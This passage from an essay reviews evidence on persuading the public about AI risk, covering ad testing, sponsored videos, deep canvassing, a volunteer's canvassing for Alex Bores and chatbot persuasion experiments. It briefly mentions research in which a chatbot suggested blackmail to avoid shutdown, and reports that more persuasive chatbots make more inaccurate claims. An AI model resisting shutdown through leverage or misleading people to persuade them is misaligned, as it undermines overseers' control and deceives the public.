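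Professional experience doesn't help much either. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) compared predictions about 172 written political messages made by people who work in politics and by members of the public. Both groups did barely better than chance, according to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*. AI campaigners who argue for hours over whether to say "superintelligence" or "smarter-than-human AI" are probably wasting their time unless they then test both terms.

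### What the best-tested message gains

Suppose a campaign makes five advertisements and runs the one that does best in a test. With a perfect test, the winner would on average be about 1.16 standard deviations better than a randomly chosen advertisement, if the true effects follow a bell curve. A real test sometimes picks an advertisement that was merely lucky, so the expected gain is smaller:

gain = 1.16 × τ² ÷ √(τ² + s²)

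Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects and s is the standard error of each advertisement's result. If 1,000 people see each advertisement, and earlier answers explain 60% of the variation in later ones, s is about 1 point on an evenly split yes-or-no question. Putting the archive's figures into the formula gives these gains in percentage points, with the increase relative to an average advertisement in brackets.

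| Elections | Average effect | τ | Gain from a perfect test | Gain from a test with 1,000 people each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below president | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 (71%) | 1.3 (58%) |
| 2020, below president | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 (48%) | 0.3 (22%) |
| 2020, president | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 (44%) | 0.1 (13%) |

Testing pays for itself when the better advertisement makes up for the airtime given up to fund the test. For a relative gain of g, the test must cost less than g ÷ (1 + g) of the total budget. With a gain of 22%, the limit is about 18%, so a $20,000 test would pay for itself once the budget passed roughly $110,000. The budget would have to be about $180,000 with a gain of 13%, and only about $55,000 with a gain of 58%. Making four extra advertisements also costs money, which raises all of these minimum budgets. Hewitt and his co-authors ran much more detailed simulations and concluded that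 campaigns should often spend over 10% of their media budget on tests.

Effects are far smaller in the field than in surveys, by a factor of about 100 for the 2020 races below the presidency. The relative gain from testing advertisements holds in the field only if the one that does best in the survey also does best on television and keeps its lead over time. A survey taken straight after the video can't show whether the lead lasts. For an AI campaign that wants lasting change, the obvious remedy is to survey the same people again a month later before choosing an advertisement.

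Small AI groups might do best to share an advertising test, since few of them spend enough on ads to justify running their own. But they should expect the results to become outdated, as they did between 2018 and 2020.

### A candidate race or an unfamiliar ballot measure

So far AI risk looks more like a ballot measure. In polls, views on AI safety differ little by party, and many people have no settled opinion. Kalla and Broockman theorize that persuasion works under roughly these conditions, because a message can still tell people something new and no party label overrides it.

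Evidence on other policy issues is also somewhat hopeful. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) randomly assigned people to read opinion articles and found shifts of about half a point on a seven-point scale that lasted at least a month. That is roughly 8 points on a 0–100 scale, compared with about 1 point for the presidential advertisements. The comparison favours the articles, because people in a survey read them properly and few people read a leaflet that way. Still, an argument about a policy seems able to shift opinion more than an advertisement for a candidate.

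The counterargument is that people now hear about AI constantly, so a campaign's arguments may be less new to them than campaigners imagine. Organised opponents have also appeared. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump call AI safety advocates "doomers" who are holding back American progress. Once voters hear both sides and learn which side their own party favours, the conditions start to resemble a general election.

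Ballot measure campaigners also know the date of the vote, so they can send their letters the week before and need the effect to last only a few days. Most decisions about AI, however, happen in legislatures and agencies over years. Kalla and Broockman note that all the experiments on primaries and ballot measures took place close to the vote, so those encouraging 3- and 4-point averages are little evidence of how long the effects would last.

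On balance, the ballot-measure comparison is the better guide for a campaign about a specific, unfamiliar policy, such as mandatory testing before release. The candidate comparison fits better when a group tries to elect or defeat someone over AI in a general election. Spending on general-election persuasion has the worst record in this literature, but it may work better if the group can find voters who already care about AI and don't know where the candidate stands.

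### Paid videos and content creators

Much of the recent paid work on AI risk consists of online videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a push to recruit creators who already have an audience, including people who used to make videos about climate change or romance novels. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen of them for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their output during the fellowship dealt with AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as catastrophe.

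ControlAI, a British non-profit that warns about superintelligent AI, pays established channels to cover the subject. Its own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of the science programme *SciShow* drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with AI risk, has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

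Those figures measure reach. The Inquirer's account mentions no evaluation with a comparison group or measure of whether viewers changed their minds. The view count for the *SciShow* episode would be the same whether or not it persuaded anyone. If every view came from a different person and the episode raised concern by 1 percentage point, it would have made about 18,000 more people concerned.

A long video from a presenter viewers already like could well do more than a 30-second advertisement. But presenters don't always share the sponsor's view. Hank Green, *SciShow*'s best-known figure, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us, though he takes the other side seriously.

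Creators run informal experiments to see what gets clicks. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, had a poorly performing video about a chatbot that suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the research paper, and the video went on to reach 10 million views. The new title may well have brought in most of those viewers, although he had no comparison group. The view count also doesn't measure whether viewers came away more worried about AI or more inclined to think the whole subject sensational.

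ControlAI could find out without much difficulty by running a randomised test of the sponsored episode, with another episode of the same programme as the placebo. It could also buy advertising for the episode in randomly chosen regions and compare them with the rest, as the Texas researchers did with Perry's advertisements, to learn what happens when people are free to scroll past. One funder alone puts $100,000 a month into such videos, so even a test that cost a month's spending would be easy to justify.

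## Deep canvassing

Deep canvassing reaches far fewer people than advertisements and short doorstep visits, but its effects have a better record of lasting. The effects of ads and short visits are small and seem to fade within weeks. In deep canvassing, the canvasser and voter talk for ten minutes or more. The canvasser asks what the voter thinks, listens, and swaps personal stories with them instead of delivering a message. Staff at the Los Angeles LGBT Center began working this way around 2012, when they visited people who had voted against same-sex marriage.

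Deep canvassing has changed attitudes towards transgender people and immigrants in several randomised experiments, and in two of those experiments the change lasted at least three months. Results on other subjects are mixed, and nobody seems to have run such an experiment on AI risk.

### What happens at the door

*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) describes an immigration canvass that follows the usual order. The canvasser names a policy, such as legal status for people whose parents brought them to the United States illegally as children, and asks the voter to rate their support, often on a scale up to 10. The canvasser then asks why the voter chose that rating and what considerations they see on each side.

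While the voter answers, the canvasser listens and shows no disapproval, even if the voter says something hostile about immigrants. Canvassers were trained to make clear to voters that they were "curious about their honest experience, whatever it is".

The canvasser then tells a story about an immigrant they know, or about their own life if they are an immigrant. They ask the voter about a time when the voter really needed compassion and someone showed it. The canvasser asks what that experience might suggest about immigrants' lives, and hopes the voter will draw the conclusion aloud. The canvasser waits until after this exchange to correct common misconceptions and explain why they support the policy. At the end, the canvasser asks for the rating again, and whether the conversation changed anything.

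Deep canvassing rests on the theory that people resist persuasion partly to protect their self-image. Someone who gives way in an argument has to admit they were wrong, and may feel that a stranger has manipulated them. Arguments are also easy to answer. A voter who hears that immigrants are a small share of the population can reply that they will still compete for jobs. A story gives the voter less to rebut, and people have little reason to resist a conclusion they reached themselves. Dave Fleischer, who founded the Los Angeles centre's canvassing programme, told The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, what voters remembered afterwards: "They remembered we were nice, and they remembered what they told us."

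Finding the right question takes time. The immigration groups spent about two months preparing, including six weeks testing prompts on voters outside the study. They dropped a prompt that asked about a time the voter had shown compassion to someone else, because canvassers felt it produced less understanding of immigrants' lives.

The second rating is a useful part of the conversation but poor evidence that the conversation worked. In an exchange about abortion described by KFF Health News, a voter says there should be no judgement, the canvasser asks "So that would be a 10?", and the voter agrees. The canvasser suggested the number herself, after several minutes of pleasant conversation.

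### LaCour and Green's fraudulent study

The first well-known evidence for deep canvassing was false. In December 2014, Michael LaCour and Donald Green published a study in *Science* about the Los Angeles centre's conversations on same-sex marriage. According to The Assembly, they concluded that a 20-minute conversation with a gay canvasser produced a large change in attitudes that lasted at least nine months. The result inspired new campaigns and changed where funders put their money.

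David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, political scientists who had studied under Green, tried to repeat the work and couldn't. They then examined the data with a colleague, Peter Aronow. The opinions LaCour said he had collected before the canvass were statistically indistinguishable from those in an existing national survey. People's answers also changed unusually little over time, and the changes looked like noise from a perfect bell curve, whereas real people answer surveys much more erratically.

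Green asked *Science* to retract the paper, which it did on 28 May 2015. LaCour denied the accusations but said he had no proof because the original data no longer existed, according to PBS's *Face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says*. Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) reports that he admitted falsifying some details, including how he collected the data.

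### The Miami experiment

Broockman and Kalla continued with their own study. In December 2014 the Miami-Dade county commission had passed a law banning discrimination against transgender people, and LGBT organisations feared a backlash. In June 2015, volunteers and staff went door to door to talk about the law.

For *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) invited 68,378 registered voters to what looked like an unrelated online survey, and 1,825 took part. They randomly assigned half to the deep canvassing conversation and half to a placebo conversation about recycling. The 56 canvassers, 15 of them transgender, reached 501 people.

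The canvassers told voters they might one day have to vote on whether to repeal the law, asked for their views, and showed a video with arguments on both sides. Then they asked each voter about a time when others had judged them negatively for being different, and encouraged them to use that experience to understand what transgender people go through. Psychologists call this analogic perspective-taking.

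The conversation raised people's ratings of transgender people by about 10 points on a "feeling thermometer", a scale of how warmly they feel towards a group. For comparison, Americans' average rating of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The researchers surveyed people after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months, and the canvassed group was more accepting each time. Both Republicans and Democrats changed their views, and first-time canvassers were also effective.

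The canvassed and comparison groups supported the law equally after three days and after three weeks. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the comparison group didn't know the word "transgender", so they registered a plan to define it in the six-week survey. When they added the definition, support in the comparison group fell, and the canvassed group's support was 0.36 points higher on a scale from −3 to +3, or about 6 points on a 0–100 scale.

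This matters for anyone planning to ask the public about "superintelligence" or "alignment". If people don't know a word, a question that uses it can miss a real change in their views. But an effect that appears only after researchers reword the question is less convincing than one found with the original wording, even when they announce the new wording in advance.

In the same survey, everyone watched one of three real attack advertisements with hostile stereotypes of transgender people, then answered the question about the law again. Support fell in both groups, but the canvassed group stayed 0.40 points ahead. By three months the effect of the advertisements had worn off, and the canvassed group was still 0.30 points ahead. Few persuasive messages have passed a test like this, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. Both gaps are significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for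 a difference only in the expected direction, and would narrowly fail the usual two-tailed test.

The Miami study supports the general method of deep canvassing, but Retraction Watch went too far in writing that it suggested the retracted paper had been right after all. The study used shorter conversations about a different subject, and canvassers who did not belong to the group under discussion also changed people's minds. The retracted paper still provides no evidence about same-sex marriage, because LaCour couldn't show that he had collected the data.

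### Which part of the conversation does the work

The Miami conversations combined so many elements that no one could tell which mattered. Some of the effect might have come from explaining who transgender people are. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran three more experiments in seven places, with organisations that had never done this sort of canvassing.

The first of these, the immigration canvass, took place in Tennessee and California in the run-up to the 2018 midterm elections, while President Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants. The researchers randomly assigned people to the full conversation, a version without the exchange of stories, or a placebo. The shorter version still corrected misconceptions and argued for the policies, as an ordinary canvass would, but only the full version had a detectable effect.

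The other two experiments, both about transgender people, tested cheaper versions. In one, some canvassers exchanged stories with voters at the door and showed them a video in which a transgender woman described a restaurant manager trying to force her to use the men's toilets. Others only showed and discussed the video. In the other experiment, canvassers exchanged stories by phone.

The table gives the average effect across all follow-up surveys. The average includes everyone who came to the door or the phone, even people who soon ended the conversation. The percentage-point column shows the change each effect would equal on an evenly split yes-or-no question.

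| Conversation | Average length | Effect (d) | In percentage points | Last survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people, Miami | 10 minutes | 0.16 | 8 | 3 months |
| Immigrants, with stories | 11 minutes | 0.08 | 4 | 3–6 months |
| Immigrants, without stories | 5 minutes | 0.02 (not significant) | 1 | 3–6 months |
| Transgender people, stories and video | 10.5 minutes | 0.08 | 4 | 1 month |
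| Transgender people, video only | 7.7 minutes | 0.08 | 4 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, by phone | 6.6 minutes | 0.04 | 2 | 1 month |

The comparison between the two immigration conversations is the best evidence that stories matter. But the version with stories lasted twice as long, so the extra time and attention might explain some of the difference. Kalla and Broockman reply that a longer conversation did no better than a shorter one in the doorstep experiment on transgender people. This partly answers the objection, although both of those conversations contained a story.

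Voters who only watched a video of a stranger's story moved about as much as voters who also told their own, though the study was too small to rule out a meaningful difference. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) later separated three ways of using stories. They favour perspective-getting, in which the voter hears about the experience of someone in the group. So the voter's own story may matter less to the exchange than canvassers tend to believe.

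The effects were about half as large as in Miami. Kalla and Broockman attribute this mainly to the organisations being less experienced, as most AI groups would be. Programmes also often do worse when new organisations adopt them on a larger scale. For planning, 4 points is a more sensible expectation than 8.

The immigration effect lasted well. On policy it was 0.11 standard deviations after a week and 0.08 about four and a half months later, so a little over 70% remained. (The figure at one month was 0.06, lower than at the end, which gives an idea of how much chance moves these estimates around.)

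Much of the change in policy views came from people who supported a policy more strongly than before. On average, the share of pro-immigrant policies that people strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%. The share they supported at all rose by 2.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. This pattern might help efforts to persuade people about AI risk, because most people already favour safeguards but hold the view weakly.

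### Results on abortion, jails and climate

The null result on abortion in Los Angeles also came from a deep canvass, in which volunteers from the LGBT centre asked voters about their own mistakes in relationships. The centre had as much experience with the method as anyone, so poor technique probably doesn't explain the result. Perhaps opinions on abortion were too settled, or perhaps people didn't learn much about abortion from a story about a bad relationship.

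A later trial on the same subject, reported in *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla, Levine and Broockman, 2022), went better. It involved 52 canvassers from Planned Parenthood of Northern New England and 1,034 voters. Moral reframing means making the case for a policy in terms of values the listener already holds. Campaigns usually have to guess those values, but these canvassers listened for them as each voter talked and adapted their appeal on the spot. A voter who kept returning to personal freedom would hear a different case from one who talked about caring for family.

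The conversations had large effects on people's interest in taking action, but the researchers report only "some evidence" that views on policy changed. That pattern would suit an AI campaign that already has broad but passive support. However, people who say in a survey that they are interested in acting may not go on to act.

The effects of deep canvassing seem to have been less durable on criminal justice. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes? (2025)* reports a placebo-controlled experiment on building support for reducing the number of people in jail. Half of the conversations openly discussed racism against black people, and the other half left race out. Both versions raised support for the policies a week later, but the effects held up less well after people saw an opposing message and after six months. The Miami effects lasted three months and withstood opposing messages,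 but that may not carry over to other issues. This matters for AI because opponents of regulation have plenty of money for opposing messages.

Climate change is the closest parallel to AI risk among the topics canvassers have tried, since it is also a large, abstract danger that lies partly in the future. Kalla and Broockman say personal stories about climate change may be harder to find, and they leave open whether deep canvassing would work on it.

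The best-documented attempt comes from Neighbours United, an environmental group in British Columbia. From 2020 to 2023, its canvassers spoke with 1,842 people in two small towns, Trail and Cranbrook, about renewable energy and tax breaks for oil and gas companies. In *Changing the Climate and Energy Conversation*, the group reports a "persuasion rate" of 40.1% in Trail and 37.3% in Cranbrook.

Those rates exclude people the group judged unable to move significantly, such as those who already agreed. In Trail, 264 people moved, which is 40.1% of the roughly 660 people counted but 22% of the 1,181 people canvassers spoke to. In Cranbrook, 66 of the 661 people they spoke to moved, or 10%. Future of Good's *Deep canvassing* overstates the Trail result further by describing it as over 40% of "citizens". All these figures come from ratings at the door, with no comparison group.

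Trail's council voted unanimously in April 2022 to move the town to green energy by 2050. The 506 residents who added their names in support may well have helped, whether or not the conversations changed their minds.

Neighbours United later invited everyone it had canvassed to a community discussion. Nine people came, and none of them had changed their minds during the canvass. This shows very little, although the group took it seriously. About 18% of the people canvassed had changed their minds, and if they were as likely to attend as anyone else, there was about a one in six chance that none of them would be among the nine.

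*Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment (2026)* reports a small doorstep experiment in which research assistants read a script to 158 US residents. It found a change in beliefs. But consensus messaging means telling people how far scientists agree, so this was short canvassing, and the experiment doesn't show what exchanging stories about climate would achieve.

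### Why AI risk is a harder subject for stories

Most of the successful trials concerned a group of people. A voter can meet a transgender person or hear one speak, and nearly everyone has felt judged or needed compassion. A story about a member of the group also bears directly on what the voter believes about it. If someone thinks of immigrants as dangerous strangers, hearing about a particular immigrant gives them a real reason to reconsider.

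Nobody has a personal story about AI causing human extinction, but people do have stories about nearer harms, such as a job that disappeared, a child who confided in a chatbot, or an automated system that refused a claim and left no human to appeal to. These stories would suit a canvass on jobs or child safety well. They are weak evidence about extinction, however, because a person can be helpless against an insurance company's software while its managers remain in full control of it. A canvasser who moves straight from such a story to extinction is relying on a loose association that an opponent could undo with one question.

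A story about someone else may be more promising, since the video of a stranger worked in the transgender experiment. An AI campaign could film a researcher who left a company over safety, describing what they saw and why they left. Voters would then hear about an actual event related to the risk. The story would still be about one person's judgement, though, and voters could reasonably wonder why other researchers stayed.

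AI campaigners may also not need the method's main strength. Deep canvassing is supposed to get past defensiveness, and few people's identity depends on believing that AI is safe. If voters doubt the danger because it sounds like science fiction, or because they have never thought about it, a short, clear explanation might work as well. The failure of arguments on immigration is weak evidence against this, because most voters had been hearing those arguments for years. In the ballot-measure experiments, ordinary campaign contact raised support by about 3 points on average, not far below the 4 points from deep canvassing on immigration.

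My guess is that deep canvassing is most worth using to get people who already agree to care more and to act. But sceptics can reasonably object that a ten-minute visit takes a great deal of volunteers' time, and that no trial has compared it with other ways of mobilising people on AI.

### Canvassing for Alex Bores

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published randomised trial of doorstep conversations about AI risk, deep or short. The available evidence is a volunteer's account of campaigning for Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who made AI policy a central issue in his 2026 run for Congress in Manhattan.

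The volunteer had done about 160 hours of persuasive canvassing for various campaigns since 2020, including around five shifts for Bores. On those shifts, they had 4 to 8 conversations an hour that they judged persuasive. A conversation counted if the voter took a leaflet or left their details, and the volunteer believed the voter had become at least 15% more likely to vote for Bores as a result. About 90% of voters stayed for the whole conversation, which the volunteer had never seen with any other issue. The other AI-minded volunteers reportedly had similar experiences.

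This is useful evidence that people in one part of Manhattan were willing to talk about AI, but much weaker evidence that talking persuaded them. There was no comparison group or later survey, and the volunteer often spoke with people who had stopped to read a flyer, so they were probably more interested than most. The 15% is a guess by someone who wanted it to be true, and even professional campaigners are barely better than chance at predicting which messages persuade. If the figure means 15 percentage points, it is nearly four times the average effect of campaign contact in primaries.

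The volunteer concluded that voters had become surprisingly open to talking about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity. They used phrases such as "we could lose control over it" and said AI companies didn't understand how their own systems worked. They did not ask voters to agree that they worried more about extinction than unemployment.

One reader objected that voters understand "loss of control" differently from campaigners. Most hostility to AI concerns its use by companies, governments and employers, which ordinary people already can't control. A voter who agrees with the phrase may be thinking of their employer. The reader compared campaigners to UFO enthusiasts who hear that astronomers worry about "the UFO problem" and conclude that astronomers believe in alien spacecraft, when the astronomers are worried about people who believe in them.

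The objection seems largely right, and it applies to polls too. When 85% of Americans say they are concerned about losing human oversight of AI, nobody knows how many are picturing a system that resists being switched off. But another reader reported that ordinary people often ask whether AI will take over the world, as well as whether it will take their jobs, so some voters do have the literal meaning in mind. The volunteer's defence was that a shared sense of alarm is enough to build a political alliance. That may be true for a law on safety testing, which people can support for many reasons. The argument would fail if campaigners asked for a halt to AI development that put people out of work, because it would then matter which danger each supporter wanted to prevent.

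A campaign could settle much of this cheaply. It could ask voters, "What do you think losing control of AI would look like?" and have the answers sorted by someone who doesn't know which script each voter heard.

Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June. With 85% of votes counted, he had 35% to Micah Lasher's 39% (Washington Examiner, *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*, 2026). The result is not necessarily a verdict on AI safety as an issue, although City & State (2026) listed OpenAI among the night's winners.

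Too many other factors were at play in the primary between Micah Lasher and Alex Bores to support that conclusion. Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026) lists eight candidates, including a Kennedy grandson, and notes that the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler, had endorsed Lasher. The governor also backed Lasher. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Voters Go to the Polls Across New York to Decide Key Races* (2026) reports that political committees with an interest in AI spent $26 million. Lasher campaigned on issues such as housing and affordability, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

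The canvassing could also have worked well without noticeably changing the result. Suppose volunteers had spoken about AI with 5% of voters and raised support for Bores among them by 4 points. His overall share would have risen by only 0.2 points, and the margin was about 4 points. A narrow win would have been just as uninformative about whether the canvassing worked.

### A script for AI risk and how to test it

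An AI group could adapt the procedure roughly as follows. The wording is a starting point for several weeks of trial conversations.

1. Ask for a rating. "Some companies are trying to build AI that is smarter than people. From 0 to 10, how worried are you that people could lose control of it?" A question about safety testing would leave little room to move.
2. Ask why, and what the voter imagines. "What makes it a 4 for you? When you picture losing control, what happens?" The second question reveals whether the voter is thinking of employers, chatbots or something like an extinction scenario.
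3. Listen without correcting anything. If the voter calls it science fiction, ask which part seems least believable. Many people have probably never had to put this into words.
4. Exchange stories. The canvasser briefly tells a true one about when they began to worry, then asks, "Have you ever depended on a machine or a system that went wrong, and found that nobody could stop it?" A short video of someone who worked on AI could replace either story.
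5. Connect the story to the issue. "What do you wish had been in place?" After the answer, the canvasser states the actual claim: some leading researchers think advanced AI could escape human control and kill everyone, and others think this very unlikely. Then they ask whether anything the voter wished for would help with AI as well.
6. Ask for the rating again, and what changed it, if anything. If the voter is worried, ask them to do one specific thing, such as calling their representative about a safety bill while the canvasser is there.

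The fifth step is the most likely to fail. A story about a broken system can easily lead a voter to support inspections and off switches, but believing that AI could cause extinction requires a further argument that no story supplies. Telling voters that researchers disagree may make the conversation less persuasive that day. But the Miami canvassers also showed voters both sides, and an opponent should find it harder to surprise someone who has already heard the objection.

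A proper test would compare this script with a placebo conversation and with a plain explanation of the risk without stories. The follow-up surveys should define their terms and include an open-ended question about the country's problems, since these conversations may matter mainly because they make the risk more salient. Halfway through one of the surveys, all participants should see an opponent's advertisement.

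Suppose the effect is as large as in the immigration canvass, 0.08 standard deviations, and earlier answers explain 60% of the variation in later ones. By the earlier sample-size formula, the researchers would need follow-up answers from about 980 people in each group to detect a difference between the full script and the placebo. To test whether the stories add anything to the plain explanation, they would need to detect a difference of perhaps 0.06, which requires about 1,740 people in each group. That is more people than canvassers reached in all three groups of the immigration experiment combined, so several AI organizations would probably have to run the study together.

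## Persuasive conversations with chatbots

Deep canvassing is hard to expand because a person has to hold every conversation. A chatbot can hold thousands of written conversations at once, for a few cents each. In large experiments, these conversations often shift people's views by 10 points or more on a 0–100 scale immediately afterwards, which is more than most campaign methods achieve. But in the longest follow-up, five to ten months later, only about a seventh of the effect remained.

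### Arguing against conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, such as one about fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo, an AI model from OpenAI, condensed the theory into a short statement, and the person rated how true it was from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a three-round conversation in which the model either argued against the theory or discussed a neutral subject.

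The model could respond directly to each person's evidence, whereas a leaflet can only be used to rebut a theory in general. After about eight minutes of conversation, belief in the theory had fallen by roughly 20%. It fell 16.8 points more than in the comparison group in the first of two studies, and 12.3 points more in the second.

The researchers asked again after ten days and two months, and belief in the first study had not gone back up. About 14% of people didn't complete the follow-up. If all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

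It isn't clear that a chatbot could do as well on AI risk. A conspiracy believer relies on specific evidence that may turn out to be wrong. Someone who doubts that AI could escape human control often just feels that the idea belongs in films, so the chatbot has less to refute. On the other hand, the conversations worked better on people who trusted AI. The people a campaign most needs to persuade are those who aren't worried about AI, and they may well trust it more than average.

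### Political opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from British adults in three experiments. People rated their agreement with a political statement, talked with one of 19 AI models for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues. Averaged over all the versions tested, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to a control group. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 41% more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model.

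In a December 2025 *Nature* paper, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbot conversations about election candidates. They ran the experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that in all three countries, a brief chat moved potential voters towards the candidate they had liked less.

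This is surprising because campaign contact in general elections has almost no effect on which candidate people support. But the participants in the chatbot research had agreed to take part and knew the AI would try to persuade them, whereas the people contacted in the campaign field experiments were busy with something else. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the chatbots' effect may not carry over to real campaigns.

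A fairer comparison tests both methods in the same survey. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot was no more persuasive about immigration than a three-minute video of a teacher. In their second experiment, on three issues, a chatbot was also no more persuasive than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

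Newer models did better. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20 points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. The chatbots also had a larger effect on opinion about the minimum wage, 13.6 points compared with 5.9. The minimum-wage comparison is less secure because the advertisement failed to play, so the researchers used its effect from their earlier study. They measured opinion only immediately after the conversation.

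### Chatbots against expert humans

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with people of increasing skill. Everyone argued in typed conversations on ten British policy questions, with cash prizes for the best persuaders. Ordinary people moved their partners by 4.7 points, and the top performers in a persuasion tournament moved theirs by 7.2. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm managed 6.9. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, managed 8.3, even though they had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The chatbots moved people by 13 to 14 points.

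The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. These debaters' effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. A debater took about 95 seconds to type 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write at a human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

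The experiment shows that chatbots beat people who are typing, but they may not have the same advantage over the canvassers they would replace. People talk much faster than they type, so a canvasser on a doorstep isn't limited to 54 words every minute and a half. Experienced canvassers have also presumably held most of their thousands of conversations aloud.

### How much of the effect lasts

Four of these studies went back to the same people later.

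| Conversation | Straight afterwards | Later | Delay | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories, first study (Costello and colleagues) | 16.8 points | No significant change | 2 months | Nearly all |
| British political issues, GPT-4o (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | About 9 points | 3 to 4 points | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Immigration, average of three questions (Chen and colleagues, 2025) | 0.36 on a five-point scale | 0.21 | 5 weeks | 57% |
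| Immigration, share agreeing on one question (same study) | 13 points | 5 points | 5 weeks | 38% |
| Ten British policies, chatbots (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Ten British policies, human persuaders (same study) | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (not significant) | 5–10 months | 5% |

The two immigration rows come from the same participants, so the share of the effect that lasts depends partly on how researchers measure it. A campaign could report either 57% or 38% persistence for the same conversations. In that study, the effect of the teacher's video lasted about as well as the chatbot's, with 56% remaining on the three-question average.

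The last two rows are the most useful for planning because they cover the longest period, but they are imprecise. The chatbots' remaining effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or about 3% to 26% of the initial effect. The immigration canvass kept a much larger share of its effect for four and a half months, though on a different subject.

Some of the immediate effect may have been politeness, because the same study asked people for their opinions minutes after a chatbot had argued with them. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that politeness can't explain an effect that lasts for months. That is a good argument about the 1.9 points that lasted, but it doesn't rule out politeness as an explanation for the 11 points that disappeared.

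A campaign that wants lasting change should therefore plan for a shift of 2 points from a single conversation, and expect the 13-point shift only on the day itself. Repeated conversations might produce a larger lasting shift, but none of these follow-ups tested that.

### Why the amount of information seems to matter

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight instructions for the models. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Instructions based on deep canvassing and on moral reframing did worse than that basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

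Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, so a small organisation needn't collect personal data about the people it talks to.

In the contest with expert humans, the number of checkable claims also predicted persuasion very closely across all the human and AI versions tested. The AI made about 37 such claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

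Slowing the AI down also shortened its messages and made people wait, so the experiment can't prove that the missing claims made the difference. Chen, Kalla and Le also gave newer models the same information instruction and found no overall benefit. With it, GPT-5's effect dropped from about 20 points to 11, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 17 to 20, a change well within the margin of error.

In the transcripts, persuasion was strongly linked to the chatbot suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a representative, but had no clear link to citing sources and numbers. But the chatbot may have suggested actions mainly to people who already seemed convinced, so the suggestions could be a result of persuasion rather than a cause.

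An AI-risk group that builds a chatbot should probably start by instructing it to use plenty of facts, but the group needs to test that instruction on the model it will use. A prompt that makes one model more persuasive can halve another model's persuasive effect.

### More persuasive models are less accurate

Models get a larger share of their claims wrong when they make many claims quickly. Fact-checking in the 2025 experiments rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o the figure was 62% when it was instructed to supply information and 78% under other instructions. In one test of GPT-4.5, accuracy fell similarly, from 70% to 56%.

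Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training would produce an effect of 15.9 points. Each conversation would contain 22.5 checkable claims, 30% of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven false or misleading claims per conversation, compared with about one for the average version they tested.

The false claims don't seem to make chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell slightly, but it became no more persuasive. The errors therefore look like a by-product of making many claims, and a campaign could in principle remove them without losing persuasiveness.

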